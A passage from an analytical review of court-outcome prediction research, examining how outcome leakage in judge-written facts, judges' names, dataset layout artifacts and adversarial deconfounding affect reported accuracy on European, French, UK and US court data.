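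The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each cause. To measure leakage alone, a researcher would have to keep the Court's findings and remove only what reveals the outcome. Someone who doesn't know the verdict could rewrite the facts, for example. Watson and colleagues later tried masking revealing phrases in employment tribunal decisions.

### Three tasks called prediction

Machine-learning researchers often use "prediction" for any assignment of a label, including one that is already known, while lawyers usually mean a statement about the future. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022) separates three tasks:

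- Outcome identification is finding the verdict in a text that contains it.
- Outcome-based categorisation is sorting judgments by their outcome, using other parts of their text, such as the facts.
- Outcome forecasting is predicting a decision from information that existed before the court made it.

In *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues used identification to replace manual collection of data on evictions. Categorisation can help researchers find patterns in past decisions, but only forecasting can give a litigant any information about a pending case. The experiments of 2016 and 2020 were both categorisation, even when the test cases came from later years, because the text was still written after the decision.

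Few researchers have tested forecasting. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers published since 2014 that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 of them, about 7%, used data suitable for forecasting, and only seven of those worked from text. Three more may have qualified, but their data were private. The count is approximate because the reviewers relied on each paper's description of its data, but small errors would hardly change the conclusion.

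Accuracy on suitable data was also much lower, ranging from 56% to 79%. Only one text-based paper got above 70%, reaching 75% with communicated cases from the European Court. The 2021 experiment then got 65% to 68% with a similar but smaller dataset. Medvedeva and McBride cite a reported accuracy of 98% for the same court. These figures come from different datasets and sometimes different tasks, so the comparison on identical cases is better evidence of how much the timing of the text matters.

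Medvedeva and McBride do not object to training on judgments, as long as the test uses only information from before the decision. They also object to popular benchmarks that take their facts from judgments, including a Chinese collection of more than two million cases. A better score on such a benchmark may not mean a better forecast. In the 2019 test, Hierarchical BERT scored 0.13 higher than the support vector machine on facts from the final judgments, but 0.01 lower on the earlier summaries.

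### Predicting from the evidence

*Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?* (Medvedeva, 2025) criticises newer models that give a legal explanation with their verdict, because many of them, like earlier systems, still start from facts that a court wrote after deciding the case. Those models explain outcomes that were already known when the facts were written.

In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) tried to start earlier, with the evidence. They collected 657 Chinese civil cases and asked language models whether the court had fully supported, partly supported or rejected each of the plaintiff's claims. The models judged the claims directly from the list of evidence, from their own predictions of the facts the court would find, or from the facts the court had actually found.

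The four general-purpose models averaged 46.7% accuracy from the evidence alone, 48.2% with predicted facts and 50.5% with the court's facts. Predicting the facts first therefore recovered about 1.4 of the 3.7 points lost by not having the court's version. Always answering "fully supported" would have given 38.7%, so none of these scores is high. With the court's facts, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 56.4%. Much stronger models have since replaced it and might well do better.

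The gap is much smaller than in most years of the European experiment. This may be because these models answered from a prompt, without first training on thousands of judgments from the same court, so they had less opportunity to learn which phrases in the facts go with which outcome. But this is only a guess, since the courts, tasks and measures all differ.

It is also unclear why the court's facts helped. They raised average accuracy by 5.9 points in cases where the defendant had submitted no evidence, but by only 2.3 points where both sides had submitted evidence. If the facts helped mainly by settling conflicts in the evidence, the gain should have been larger in the second group. The court's account may have supplied details missing from the evidence list, or its wording may have hinted at the outcome.

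Liu and colleagues also varied the order of the evidence, which should not affect the outcome. In cases where both sides had submitted evidence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that the plaintiff would lose everything 2% of the time when the plaintiff's evidence came last and 18% of the time when the defendant's came last. Its predictions clearly depended on the order. Plaintiffs actually lost everything in 17% of these cases. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the same period, predicted such losses in 29% to 30% of cases with either order, but this does not prove that order had no effect, since changes in individual cases could cancel out.

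Even these evidence lists were written after the decision, because Liu and colleagues extracted them from published judgments. The lists in judgments are usually summaries that leave out much of the original evidence, and the judge who wrote a summary may have described the decisive items more fully. Medvedeva and McBride propose collecting documents from pending cases, recording the model's forecasts, and waiting for the court to decide. This could take years at the European Court, but no one could have written the inputs to fit the verdict.

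## Predicting outcomes from the names of the judges

In one experiment in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) gave a model only the surnames of the judges who sat on each case, from a pool of 185. Because the model received no facts, complaint or law, it cannot have been applying the Convention. Any accuracy above chance must come from something else that correlates with the outcome.

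They again trained one support vector machine per article, on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so chance accuracy was 50%. They split the cases into ten parts and tested each part with a model trained on the other nine. Average accuracy was 65%, ten points lower than with the text models. It ranged from 56% for Article 10 (freedom of expression) to 73% for Article 13 (the right to an effective remedy), and was 66% for Article 14 (discrimination).

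The paper also gives higher figures, 79% for Article 13 and 73% for Article 14, from a second test on leftover cases. The figures from the balanced data are more informative, because each leftover set contains only one outcome. The set for Article 13 has 1,060 violations and the set for Article 14 has 44 non-violations, so a program that always answered "violation" would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

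Balanced data also have a drawback. Commenting on an earlier version of the paper, Daniel Chen (2018, *Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights discussion*) pointed out that about 80% of the outcomes in the full collection were violations, so always guessing "violation" would beat the text models. It would beat predictions from the names by even more. This is a good objection to using the names to forecast outcomes, but not to the finding that they correlate with outcomes.

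### What a judge's name stands for

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling concluded that the judges in the chamber influence the decision "to a large extent". Their data can't establish this because they record what the whole chamber decided, usually seven judges, and not how each judge voted. The researchers themselves warn that a judge whose name counts towards a violation may have voted against finding one.

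Their example is the Polish judge Lech Garlicki. In the Article 13 data, he sat in 6 of the 106 cases where the court found a violation and 38 of the 106 where it found none. A program that answered "no violation" whenever Garlicki sat, and "violation" otherwise, would have been right in 138 of the 212 cases, or 65%.

But these chambers found violations much more often than the count of 6 to 38 suggests. To balance the data, the researchers had kept only about 9% of the violation cases, chosen at random, and 80% of the non-violations. Scaling the counts back up gives roughly 70 violations and 50 non-violations, though the violation figure is rough because it is based on only six cases. Garlicki's chambers probably found a violation more often than not, but less often than the Court as a whole, which did so in about 90% of these cases. Under Article 14 the counts were almost even, at 34 violations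 and 36 non-violations.

The names could also predict outcomes even if no judge influenced them. The accused state's own judge always sits, and each state has only one judge at a time. A Russian judge's name therefore appears in every case against Russia during that judge's term, and in some cases against other states. The combination of names also narrows the date. If some states lose more often than others, or the Court receives different complaints in different years, a model could use the names in place of the country and the period. The paper reports how the Court assigns national judges but does not test this explanation, so it remains an inference. It is plausible because the text models also picked up place names.

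Random splitting may also have made outcomes easier to predict from the judges' names. If one chamber decided several similar complaints, some could have ended up in the training data and others in the test data, and the list of names would be enough to match them.

Suppose Judge Marsh now applies the deposit rule exactly, but hears every dispute from the harbour district, where one large landlord routinely keeps deposits without grounds. Tenants win 80% of the cases before Marsh and 50% of those before the town's other judge. Marsh's name predicts the outcome well, but Marsh isn't the cause of the higher win rate. If the two judges swapped districts for a year, tenants in the harbour district would still win 80% of their cases. If tenants in Marsh's new district won 80% instead, Marsh would be the cause of the difference.

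The European Court can't easily run that swap, but researchers could approximate it. They could train a model on the accused state, the year and the Section of the Court (one of the five groups in which its judges sit), then add the judges' names. If the first model reached 65% accuracy and the names did not improve on it, there would be no reason to attribute that accuracy to the judges. An improvement would suggest that the judges matter, although it could also reflect how a Section divides its work. Better evidence would come from cases against the same state, in the same Section and year, where a lottery decided which judges joined the national judge. If the Court found violations clearly more often when a particular judge sat, that judge probably changed some outcomes.

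The missing votes are a separate problem. Dissenting opinions, where judges publish them, would reveal some of the votes. For courts that publish only collective, unanimous decisions, Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025), in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, developed a statistical method for estimating individual judges' leanings.

### The US Supreme Court, where the votes are public

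American researchers have had an easier time because the Supreme Court publishes each justice's vote. *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes* (2012) examines whether an algorithm could replace a justice using only the other justices' votes and the court's voting record, without any information about the law or the case.

The best-known forecasting system, which Bex and Prakken discuss, is by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman. Its final version, published in 2017, used data covering about two centuries and correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of individual votes. Their 2014 paper, *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*, describes an earlier version that predicted some justices' votes much better than others'. It did fairly well on Douglas, Brennan and Thomas, for example.

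An accuracy of about 70% is less impressive than it sounds, because the court usually reverses the decisions it agrees to review. Chen puts the reversal rate at about 70%, while Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, reports that always predicting a reversal is right in 63% of cases. But the court is especially useful for studying individual judges because the justices normally all hear the same cases, so differences in caseload can't explain why two of them vote differently on one case. In most courts, researchers have to rule out that explanation some other way.

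### Models of individual French judges

Zambrano tried to isolate individual judges by training a separate model on each one's past rulings. The data were 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where a child should live after the parents separate, one ruling per child, from 10,306 cases. The child went to live with the mother in 67% of the rulings, went to live with the father in 22%, and alternated between them in 10%. Zambrano chose this area because the law gives judges a lot of freedom. The Civil Code lists factors a judge may consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but does not rank them.

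French law forbids reusing judges' names to evaluate or predict their work, so Zambrano replaced the names with code words. A language model then turned each judgment into a list of facts, including what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted, any history of abuse, and whether the parents lived near the school. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of the thirteen judges with more than 300 rulings, and a general model on the other judges' 11,975 rulings, holding back 20% of each group of rulings for testing.

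The abstract compares a macro-F1 of 92.85% for the best single-judge model with 82.63% for the general model. This comparison is unfair because the two scores come from different learning methods and different cases. The single-judge score is based on 63 rulings by a judge code-named Orillon, and the general score on 2,376 rulings by many judges. The higher score is also the best of 78, one for each combination of thirteen judges, three learning methods and two ways of balancing the training data. With the other way of balancing, the same method made six errors instead of three on the same 63 rulings and scored 86.54%.

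Zambrano also ran every model on every judge's test cases, which allows a much better comparison. The table compares each judge's own model with the general model on that judge's cases.

| Learning method | Judges whose own model did better | Average lead of own model (points of macro-F1) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 | 5.3 | 0.2 to 14.6 |
| XGBoost | 9 of 13 | 2.9 | −5.5 to 10.9 |
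| Support vector machine | 9 of 13 | 5.8 | −2.4 to 17.2 |

The single-judge models still come out ahead, by about three to six points instead of ten, and they had far less training data, which counts in their favour. But for Orillon, the judge behind the headline score, the general support vector machine beat the judge's own model by 88.59% to 86.54%. One judge's row in the published XGBoost results repeats the random-forest figures, but correcting that judge's own score barely changes the average.

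Some of the remaining lead may come from siblings. There were nearly two rulings per case, and siblings will often have gone to the same parent. Zambrano does not mention keeping families together when splitting the data. If one child's ruling was in the training set and a sibling's was in the test set, the judge's own model had already been trained on most of the answer. The general model did not have this advantage because it was not trained on any of these thirteen judges' cases.

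The single-judge models also learned about more than the judge. Eleven of the thirteen judges sat in only one court, so their models also reflected that court's families, lawyers and local habits. The facts came from the judges' own written judgments, so a model might also have learned how its judge describes a case after deciding it. Zambrano checked the extracted outcomes against 500 hand-labelled rulings, but did not check the extracted facts this way. A general model trained on other judges from the same court and years would be a fairer comparison, though it still wouldn't rule out the effect of a judge's writing.

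If each judge had a distinctive way of deciding, a judge's model should do worse on other judges' cases. The models often did, but among the random forests, seven of the thirteen judges were predicted better by some other judge's model than by their own. For example, the model of a judge in Besançon scored 92.14% on the cases of a judge in Saint-Denis, Réunion, whose own model scored 84.68%. With only 72 test rulings and twelve other models, some results like this are expected by chance. Still, they make it hard to treat small differences between the scores as evidence of a judge's distinctive way of deciding.

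The parents' and child's requests were the most important features in every judge's random forest. Removing these requests from the general model lowered its macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.61. This makes legal sense, because French civil judges may rule only on what the parties request. The judges probably differ in how they weigh the other features, but the models relied heavily on ones that any judge would have to consider.

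Zambrano does not explain how the courts allocated cases among judges. If one judge received more cases involving violence, for example, that judge's model would learn from a different mix of families. A study of asylum decisions by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), which Zambrano summarises, shows why allocation matters. The study compared three judges who granted asylum unusually often with three who rarely or never did, and found that vulnerable applicants went disproportionately to the second group. Such applicants did much better before the first group, and Zambrano takes this as evidence that the judge matters more than the merits. The difference is large enough to be worrying. But if the court did not allocate cases at random, the applicants before the two groups may have differed in other ways, and choosing the six most extreme judges was bound to make the judge's identity look important.

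### When the judge really is the cause

The choice of judge can still affect the outcome. If Judge Marsh forgives a delay of a day or two, Marsh is a real cause of the outcome, because a stricter judge would decide the same file differently. A forecast based on Marsh's name will hold for as long as Marsh stays lenient and remains a judge, even though the leniency is not part of the rule.

If Marsh hears all the harbour cases, the judge's name is only a proxy for the district, and it will mislead the forecaster as soon as the town reassigns its judges. On a random test set, the forecaster's accuracy could be exactly the same whether Marsh is lenient or just hears the harbour cases.

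In custody cases, the judge's identity can affect the outcome without anyone breaking a rule. Two French judges may weigh a child's wishes differently and reach different results while both apply the Code correctly. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) points out that successful predictions from factors that should be irrelevant can reveal where judges are using discretion. *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (2026) builds a similar idea into a forecasting model for UK employment tribunals. The model can give the judge's identity more weight in some cases than in others, on the theory that rulings on the merits depend on evidence while technical disposals may depend on discretion.

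When the rule gives one answer, a test of rule application should treat the judge's name as irrelevant, even if the name would change the result in a real court. Replacing "Judge Marsh" with another name in Dana's file doesn't change the correct answer. A model that changes its verdict may be predicting the town court's decisions accurately, but it isn't applying the town's rule. The same is true of anything else that sways human judges, including sympathy for one of the parties.

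## UK Employment Tribunal decisions with revealing phrases removed

The European Court comparison couldn't isolate leakage because the earlier summaries and the final facts differed in content as well as wording. Watson and colleagues instead removed suspect phrases from a single set of texts. They used decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers, such as claims of unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages.

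A single judgment often decides several claims, and a worker may win on holiday pay but lose on discrimination. Watson and colleagues therefore predicted the outcome of each claim separately, using 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For each claim, a model received two texts that a language model had extracted from the judgment. One summarised the facts in about 80 words, and the other described the claim in a few words, such as "discrimination due to age".

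Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) produced the summaries with OpenAI's GPT-4 in an earlier project, described in *The CLC-UKET Dataset*. According to Watson and colleagues, the prompt was designed to exclude outcomes from the summaries. The published prompt lists the facts, the outcome and the reasons as separate items to extract, but it contains no instruction to keep the outcome out of the facts. Xie and colleagues warn that hints of the outcome may remain, as does *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, which uses data from the same project.

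A language model labelled the 32,030 training claims as wins, losses or "other", which covers outcomes such as an order for more evidence. A legal expert read the full judgments and labelled the 1,128 test claims. No judgment had claims in both sets, which avoids the problem that siblings may have caused in Zambrano's custody data.

Withdrawn and settled claims count as losses, even if the worker had a strong case and settled for a good sum. A program that applied employment law perfectly would get some of these claims wrong. The scores therefore measure how well a model forecasts a claim's outcome, which depends only partly on the law.

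### The scores before any phrases were removed

The model that Watson and colleagues examined most closely gives each of the 5,000 most frequent trigrams (three-word sequences) a weight for or against each outcome. Its macro-F1 was 62.27 out of 100. DeepSeek, a language model, scored 47 with no solved examples in the prompt and 54 with five. DeepSeek's scores may be too high, because the decisions are public and it could have seen some of them in training.

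Two law PhD students specialising in employment law made predictions from the same inputs and scored about 51. Watson and colleagues caution against reading the trigram model's lead as superior legal reasoning. The choice of score may also explain some of that lead. When Xie and colleagues asked two legal experts to predict the outcomes of whole cases, the experts scored 0.672 and the best model scored 0.564. That score weights each outcome by how common it is, so the experts' zero on the 11 cases labelled "other" hardly affected their result.

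In the claim-level experiment, the "other" category makes up a third of the macro-F1 score. A forecaster who scored 77 on wins, 77 on losses and zero on "other" would average about 51, the same as the experts. Much of the trigram model's lead may therefore come from predicting procedural outcomes, which are hard to guess from a short account of a workplace dispute, rather than from better predicting who wins.

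The two PhD students also looked for leakage, and at least one of them marked it in 289 of the test claims (25.6%). Most of the trained models scored substantially higher on these claims than on the other 839. The one exception was a model that counts single words, which scored 0.01 lower on them. Watson and colleagues suggest that single words can't capture the phrases that reveal an outcome. This makes sense for a word like "dismissed", which in an employment case may refer to the claim or to the worker.

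This gap suggests that the models benefit from leaks, but the two groups contain different claims, and the marked ones may be easier for other reasons. The unmarked claims may also contain leaks. The annotators had instructions to choose "none" when the text did not explicitly state the outcome, so they could have left hints unmarked, such as a remark that the tribunal had not accepted the worker's evidence.

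### Three experiments with 200 phrases

To compare the same claims with and without leaks, Watson and colleagues needed a list of phrases to remove. They asked DeepSeek whether each of the 5,000 trigrams plausibly revealed an outcome, without showing it the trigram model's weights or the case results. DeepSeek flagged 200 (4%), including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". These were more likely than the other trigrams to have very large weights.

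Watson and colleagues used the list in three ways:

- Leakage-only model: they trained a new model on the 200 phrases and nothing else. This tests whether the phrases are enough to predict outcomes.
- Test-time ablation: they kept the original model but removed the phrases from the test claims. This tests how much the trained model depends on them.
- Retraining ablation: they removed the phrases before training a new model. This tests whether the remaining text can make up for the loss.

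| Forecaster | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Program that always answers "loss" (calculated for all claims) | about 22 |
| DeepSeek, no examples | 47 |
| Legal experts | about 51 |
| DeepSeek, five examples | 54 |
| Leakage-only model | 56.07 |
| Trigram model, phrases removed at test time | 60.85 |
| Trigram model, retrained without the phrases | 61.62 |
| Original trigram model | 62.27 |

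The leakage-only model received almost none of the facts, so it couldn't have checked whether a case met the conditions of employment law. It still scored above the experts and only about six points below the original model.

Its score is also higher than leaks in the marked claims can easily explain. Suppose a model got every marked claim right and guessed blindly between "win" and "loss" for the rest. If both groups had the same mix of outcomes as the whole collection, it would score at most about 54. The 200 phrases therefore probably also help with claims in which neither annotator noticed a leak. Either the annotators missed some leaks, or the phrases contain other useful information.

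Removing the phrases at test time lowered the score by 1.42 points, which Watson and colleagues take as evidence that the model relies on them. If accuracy fell by the same amount, the model would have given about 16 fewer correct answers out of 1,128. The original model was about 40 points ahead of a program that always answers "loss", and it kept more than 96% of that lead without the phrases. The experiments had no baseline, such as the drop after removing 200 equally common phrases that don't reveal the outcome.

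The 200 phrases are almost enough on their own to predict the outcome, yet removing them hardly matters. This can happen when the rest of the text contains the same information. Suppose Dana's file states that the tenant "failed to prove" giving notice in time and that the judge "preferred the landlord's account". A program that has learned both phrases loses very little if one is deleted. A program that can work out from the date of Dana's email that the notice was too short would also lose very little. Both programs would get the same score, although only the second uses the rule.

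### Why the score recovered after retraining

After retraining without the phrases, the model scored 61.62, 0.65 points below the original. Watson and colleagues conclude that models "remain capable of extracting genuine legal signals" once the shortcuts are gone. One of them, Steffek (2026), concluded in a conference talk, *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction*, that shortcut learning "can be remedied". That may be right, but the retrained model could equally have recovered by using leaks that were not on the list of removed phrases.

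How likely this is depends on how complete the list was. A law professor and a law PhD candidate each reviewed 30 trigrams without seeing DeepSeek's answers, and they agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek's answers matched the PhD candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%. Because 20 of the 30 trigrams came from DeepSeek's list, a reviewer who called every phrase a leak would also have matched its answers 67% of the time, and one who tossed a coin would have matched them about half the time. These results give little reason to trust the list, though the sample is small.

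Watson and colleagues reply that such experiments need a list that covers most of the strong cues, even if it also includes some harmless phrases. The retraining experiment does need good coverage, but the review could barely measure coverage because only ten of its 30 trigrams came from the 4,800 that DeepSeek had cleared. If just 5% of those 4,800 revealed the outcome, the list would have missed 240 trigrams, which is more than it contains.

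Trigrams also overlap, so "the claimant failed to" contains both "the claimant failed" and "claimant failed to". DeepSeek judged each trigram separately. If DeepSeek listed only one and the researchers deleted only that feature, the model could have learned the same cue from the other. Deleting the words from the text would prevent this, but would still leave different wordings such as "did not establish".

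The existing data could be used to score the retrained model separately on the claims that the annotators marked as leaking and on those they didn't. If the model still did much better on the marked claims, some leaks probably remained. If the gap closed while the score on the unmarked claims held steady, there would be considerably stronger evidence of a real recovery.

### A suspect phrase that names a type of claim

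The list may also include phrases that don't leak anything. "Unauthorised deduction from", which both the paper and Steffek's talk give as an example of a leak that predicts a win, closely follows the statutory name of a type of claim. Section 13 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 is headed "Right not to suffer unauthorised deductions". It forbids an employer to take money from a worker's wages unless a statute or the worker's contract allows it, or the worker has agreed in writing beforehand.

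Employment Tribunal judgments use the trigram "unauthorised deduction from" in several ways. In *Luke Pollard v Mattress World NW Ltd* (2026), the judge found that the employer "made an unauthorised deduction from the claimant's wages", which reveals that the worker won. In *Mr M Grzona v Premier Management and Repairs Ltd* (2023), the judge upheld a "complaint of unauthorised deduction from wages", so the worker won there too, but the phrase only names the complaint. In *Ms A Khorenzhaia v All Saints Retail Limited* (2019), the judge ruled that the employer had not made such a deduction, and the worker lost. The trigram is identical in all three judgments, and the words that show who won fall outside it.

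The phrase could still predict wins without revealing the outcome, because some types of claim succeed much more often than others. The table below, calculated from the Ministry of Justice's *Employment Tribunals and EAT Statistics, 2011-12* (2012), covers complaints that tribunals decided in the year to March 2012. A default judgment usually means that the employer did not respond. The last column leaves out default judgments because Xie and colleagues had dropped one-page decisions, many of which were defaults or withdrawals.

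| Type of complaint | Claimant won | Claimant won, without default judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction from wages | 72% | 61% |
| Unfair dismissal | 45% | 39% |
| Race discrimination | 14% | 12% |

These figures are old, and some later releases, such as *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2024), leave out the breakdown by type of claim. Still, differences this large would make the phrase useful to a model predicting wins. The phrase is a fair cue for forecasting because a worker knows the type of claim from the start, but it doesn't show whether the conditions of the claim are met.

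Some other listed phrases are ambiguous. A claimant who "sought to amend" a claim usually did so before the decision, and "claimant failed to" may introduce a finding about the evidence or a missed meeting at work. If many of the 200 phrases are like this, the leakage-only score overstates how much the outcome leaks. The retrained model might then have recovered partly because the claim descriptions still identified the type of claim in different words.

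Researchers could measure how much of the score comes from these base rates by giving a model only the type of claim. The expert who labelled the test claims already sorted them into six categories, including unfair dismissal, discrimination and money owed. Researchers could also check whether "unauthorised deduction from" still predicts a win among claims for money owed. If it doesn't, the phrase probably predicted wins only because it identified the category.

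### From an audit to a test of rule application

Watson and colleagues recommend that anyone who trains a predictor on published judgments should report its score and also audit whether the most heavily weighted features reveal outcomes, whether the model does better on cases with leaks, and whether it still performs well when the leaks are removed. This is sensible, since each check can expose a problem that the overall score doesn't show. But masking phrases, like training a model to ignore a chosen signal, deals only with the cues that someone has thought to look for.

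A model could also pass the whole audit without applying any rule. If it always answered "win" for wage deductions and "loss" for discrimination, it would not rely on retrospective phrases, and there would be no reason to expect it to do better on leaking cases. But it would give the same answer whether or not the worker had agreed to the deduction.

Testing rule application would require claims whose outcome depends on a known condition, so researchers would have to exclude those that the parties withdrew or settled. *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* sorts outcomes into eleven kinds, which would let researchers select rulings on the merits. The inputs would also have to contain every fact needed to apply the rule. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their summaries sometimes omit decisive facts, such as the filing date of a claim that the tribunal rejected as late.

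The Khorenzhaia case shows what a suitable test might look like. The employer had paid for the worker's visa, and she had agreed in writing to repay half the cost if she resigned within two years. She resigned after about 17 months, and the employer kept £1,766 of her final salary. The tribunal dismissed her claim because she had agreed to the repayment before she resigned. If she had instead first agreed to any repayment or deduction after resigning, her agreement would have come too late under section 13 and she should win. Changing her job from project manager to accountant should not affect the outcome. The claim is for an "unauthorised deduction from wages" in every version, so a model that relies on the name of the claim will give the same answer each time.

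## Training a model to ignore legally irrelevant signals

Watson and colleagues tried to stop a model from using revealing phrases by deleting them before training. Deletion is harder when a signal, such as the accused country or the length of the text, runs through the whole document. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) instead trained the model to discard such signals. One of the researchers, an expert on the Court, judged which signals were legally irrelevant.

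### Signals created by the dataset

They used two existing collections of about 11,000 cases each and gave the model the facts section of the Court's decisions. For the older collection, the model had to say whether the Court had found any violation. The training set contained 3,551 violations and 3,549 non-violations, but about 2,600 of the non-violations were inadmissible applications, which the Court had rejected without deciding whether the state had violated anyone's rights.

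Full judgments introduce the applicant and the applicant's lawyer in the procedure section, which the dataset left out, while inadmissibility decisions introduce them at the start of the facts, which the dataset kept. This difference in layout produced several signals that have nothing to do with the merits.

| Signal | Violations | Non-violations | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts contain the word "represented" | 17% | 68% | Inadmissibility decisions mention the applicant's lawyer in the facts |
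| Average number of the first paragraph | 6.1 | 1.8 | In judgments, the numbered procedure section comes first |
| Average length in sentences | 55 | 35 | The Court needs fewer facts to dismiss an inadmissible application |
| Accused state | One mix of states | A different mix | Some complaints arise mostly against a few governments |

On the training cases, a program that answered "no violation" whenever it found "represented", and "violation" otherwise, would be right about three-quarters of the time. Santosh and colleagues also found that inserting the word into the facts of a violation case made trained neural networks change their answer to "no violation". (Their text says at one point that the word goes with violations, but their figures and this experiment both show the opposite.)

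The paragraph numbers had an even clearer effect. Removing them from the test cases lowered the ordinary model's macro-F1 from 81.2 to 51.2 out of 100, about what a coin toss would get. Some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar format. The researchers didn't check for this by removing something equally common but uninformative. A model trained without the paragraph numbers scored 82.7, so they weren't necessary for a good score.

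Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, later found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations were labelled correctly. The others included the inadmissible applications and some violations that a keyword search had missed. A model trained on these labels was therefore learning largely to distinguish between kinds of document.

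The newer collection contains only admissible cases, which avoids this problem. For the task closest to the Court's own, the model also received a list of the articles the applicant said the state had violated. The article alone helps predict the outcome. In the training data, the Court found a violation in 85% of the cases where applicants relied on Article 6 (fair trial), but in only 31% of those where they relied on Article 14 (discrimination).

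To find suspicious words, the researchers trained small decision trees, programs that predict the outcome using up to three checks on the words in the text. They noted the words the trees used, removed them from the text and repeated the process with new trees. The expert then marked a word as irrelevant if, taken alone, it couldn't form part of a legal argument. "Lawyer", "mr" and "november" clearly meet that test. But the lists for two of the tasks also include "detained", and whether the state detained someone is central to the right to liberty under Article 5. Training a model to ignore that word might remove some of the information needed to apply the rule.

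### How adversarial training works

The method trains several parts of one neural network together, and some of them have opposing aims:

1. A shared part, F, reads the facts x and turns them into a list of numbers, F(x), called the internal representation.
2. A classifier, C, uses those numbers to predict the outcome y.
3. A discriminator, Dₖ, uses the same numbers to guess an irrelevant signal yₖ, such as the accused state.
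4. After each batch of cases, training adjusts C to predict the outcome better and Dₖ to guess the signal better. It adjusts F to help C and hinder Dₖ.

Let L be the loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Each discriminator tries to minimise its own loss, L(Dₖ(F(x)), yₖ), while F and C are adjusted to minimise

L(C(F(x)), y) − Σₖ λₖ L(Dₖ(F(x)), yₖ).

The minus sign means that F's training objective improves when the discriminators do badly, and λₖ sets the weight of each signal. A "gradient reversal layer" between F and each discriminator implements this. It passes F's output forward unchanged but reverses the corrections coming back from the discriminator during training, so that they make F's output less useful to the discriminator.

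Suppose a network has learned to use "kept a copy" in the deposit cases. Its outcome loss is 0.40, and a discriminator that predicts whether the phrase was present has a loss of 0.10. With λ = 1, the total is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. If F stops recording the phrase, the discriminator can do no better than chance, and its loss rises to about 0.69. Even if the outcome loss rises to 0.50, the total falls to −0.19, so training favours dropping the phrase. F then has to predict the outcome from something else, which could be the date of Dana's email but could also be another phrase.

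### Small gains in agreement with the expert

Santosh and colleagues applied this method to three signals: the accused state, the length of the text and the listed words. To find which paragraphs most influenced the model's predictions, they used integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. They then compared these paragraphs with the ones an expert had marked as relevant. If the expert had marked five paragraphs in a case, they calculated what share of the model's five most important paragraphs the expert had also marked.

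| Model | Any violation: macro-F1 | Any violation: match with expert | Alleged articles: macro-F1 | Alleged articles: match with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 81.2 | 29.7% | 59.0 | 41.4% |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 82.7 | 31.5% | 58.8 | 41.9% |
| Numbers removed, adversarial training on all three signals | 81.5 | 34.5% | 60.6 | 44.9% |
| Paragraphs picked at random | – | 28.2% | – | 36.7% |

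(The macro-F1 for alleged articles counts a case as a non-violation of an article only if the applicant had relied on that article.)

On the first task, the ordinary model predicted well, even though the paragraphs most important to its predictions matched the expert's choices hardly more often than random paragraphs did. Adversarial training raised the match by about three points on both tasks, with little change in the prediction scores. The gain is uncertain because the first task had only 25 annotated test cases and the second had 50. If the method had no effect, a difference this large would still occur about 7% of the time on the second task.

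The expert also rated the highlighted words in 40 cases on a scale from −2 to 2. Her average rating for whether the model focused on enough of the text to support its prediction rose from 0.15 to 0.55. Her average rating for how well it avoided irrelevant words rose less, from 0.48 to 0.63.

As with Watson and colleagues' retrained model, the score may have held up because the model found other cues. Santosh and colleagues suspect this is at least part of the explanation, because more than half of the model's top paragraphs still differed from the expert's.

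The training may not have removed the targeted signals either. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, as estimated from location and wording. By the end of training, the discriminator predicted race correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance. But a new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished representation, was right 56% of the time, so the representation still contained information about race that the discriminator had missed. Santosh and colleagues report no such check, so their model may still encode the accused state.

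Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that adversarial training can also remove useful information. A discriminator may predict the unwanted signal from legitimate features that correlate with it. For example, describing repeated police beatings usually takes more sentences than describing a missed deadline, so a discriminator could predict a text's length from the beatings, and training would then push the model to ignore them. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, but in experiments on several kinds of text, adversarial training also left much of the unwanted signal in place.

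### An opening bracket and the word "the"

*Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied Legal-BERT, a language model with extra training on legal text, using the newer collection of European Court cases. In one case, removing an opening square bracket changed the model's prediction from no violation to violations of Articles 5, 9, 10, 11 and 14. In another, removing the word "the" changed the prediction from a violation of Article 3 to violations of Articles 3 and 5.

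Such changes were rare. Hiding one function word (such as "the" or "of") changed 0.22% of Legal-BERT's predictions of which articles the Court found violated. The paper also says that irrelevant changes altered at least 14.40% of the model's judgments, but none of its reported results for Legal-BERT on this task exceed 1%. The larger figure might count cases in which at least one of many edits changed the prediction, though the paper doesn't say so.

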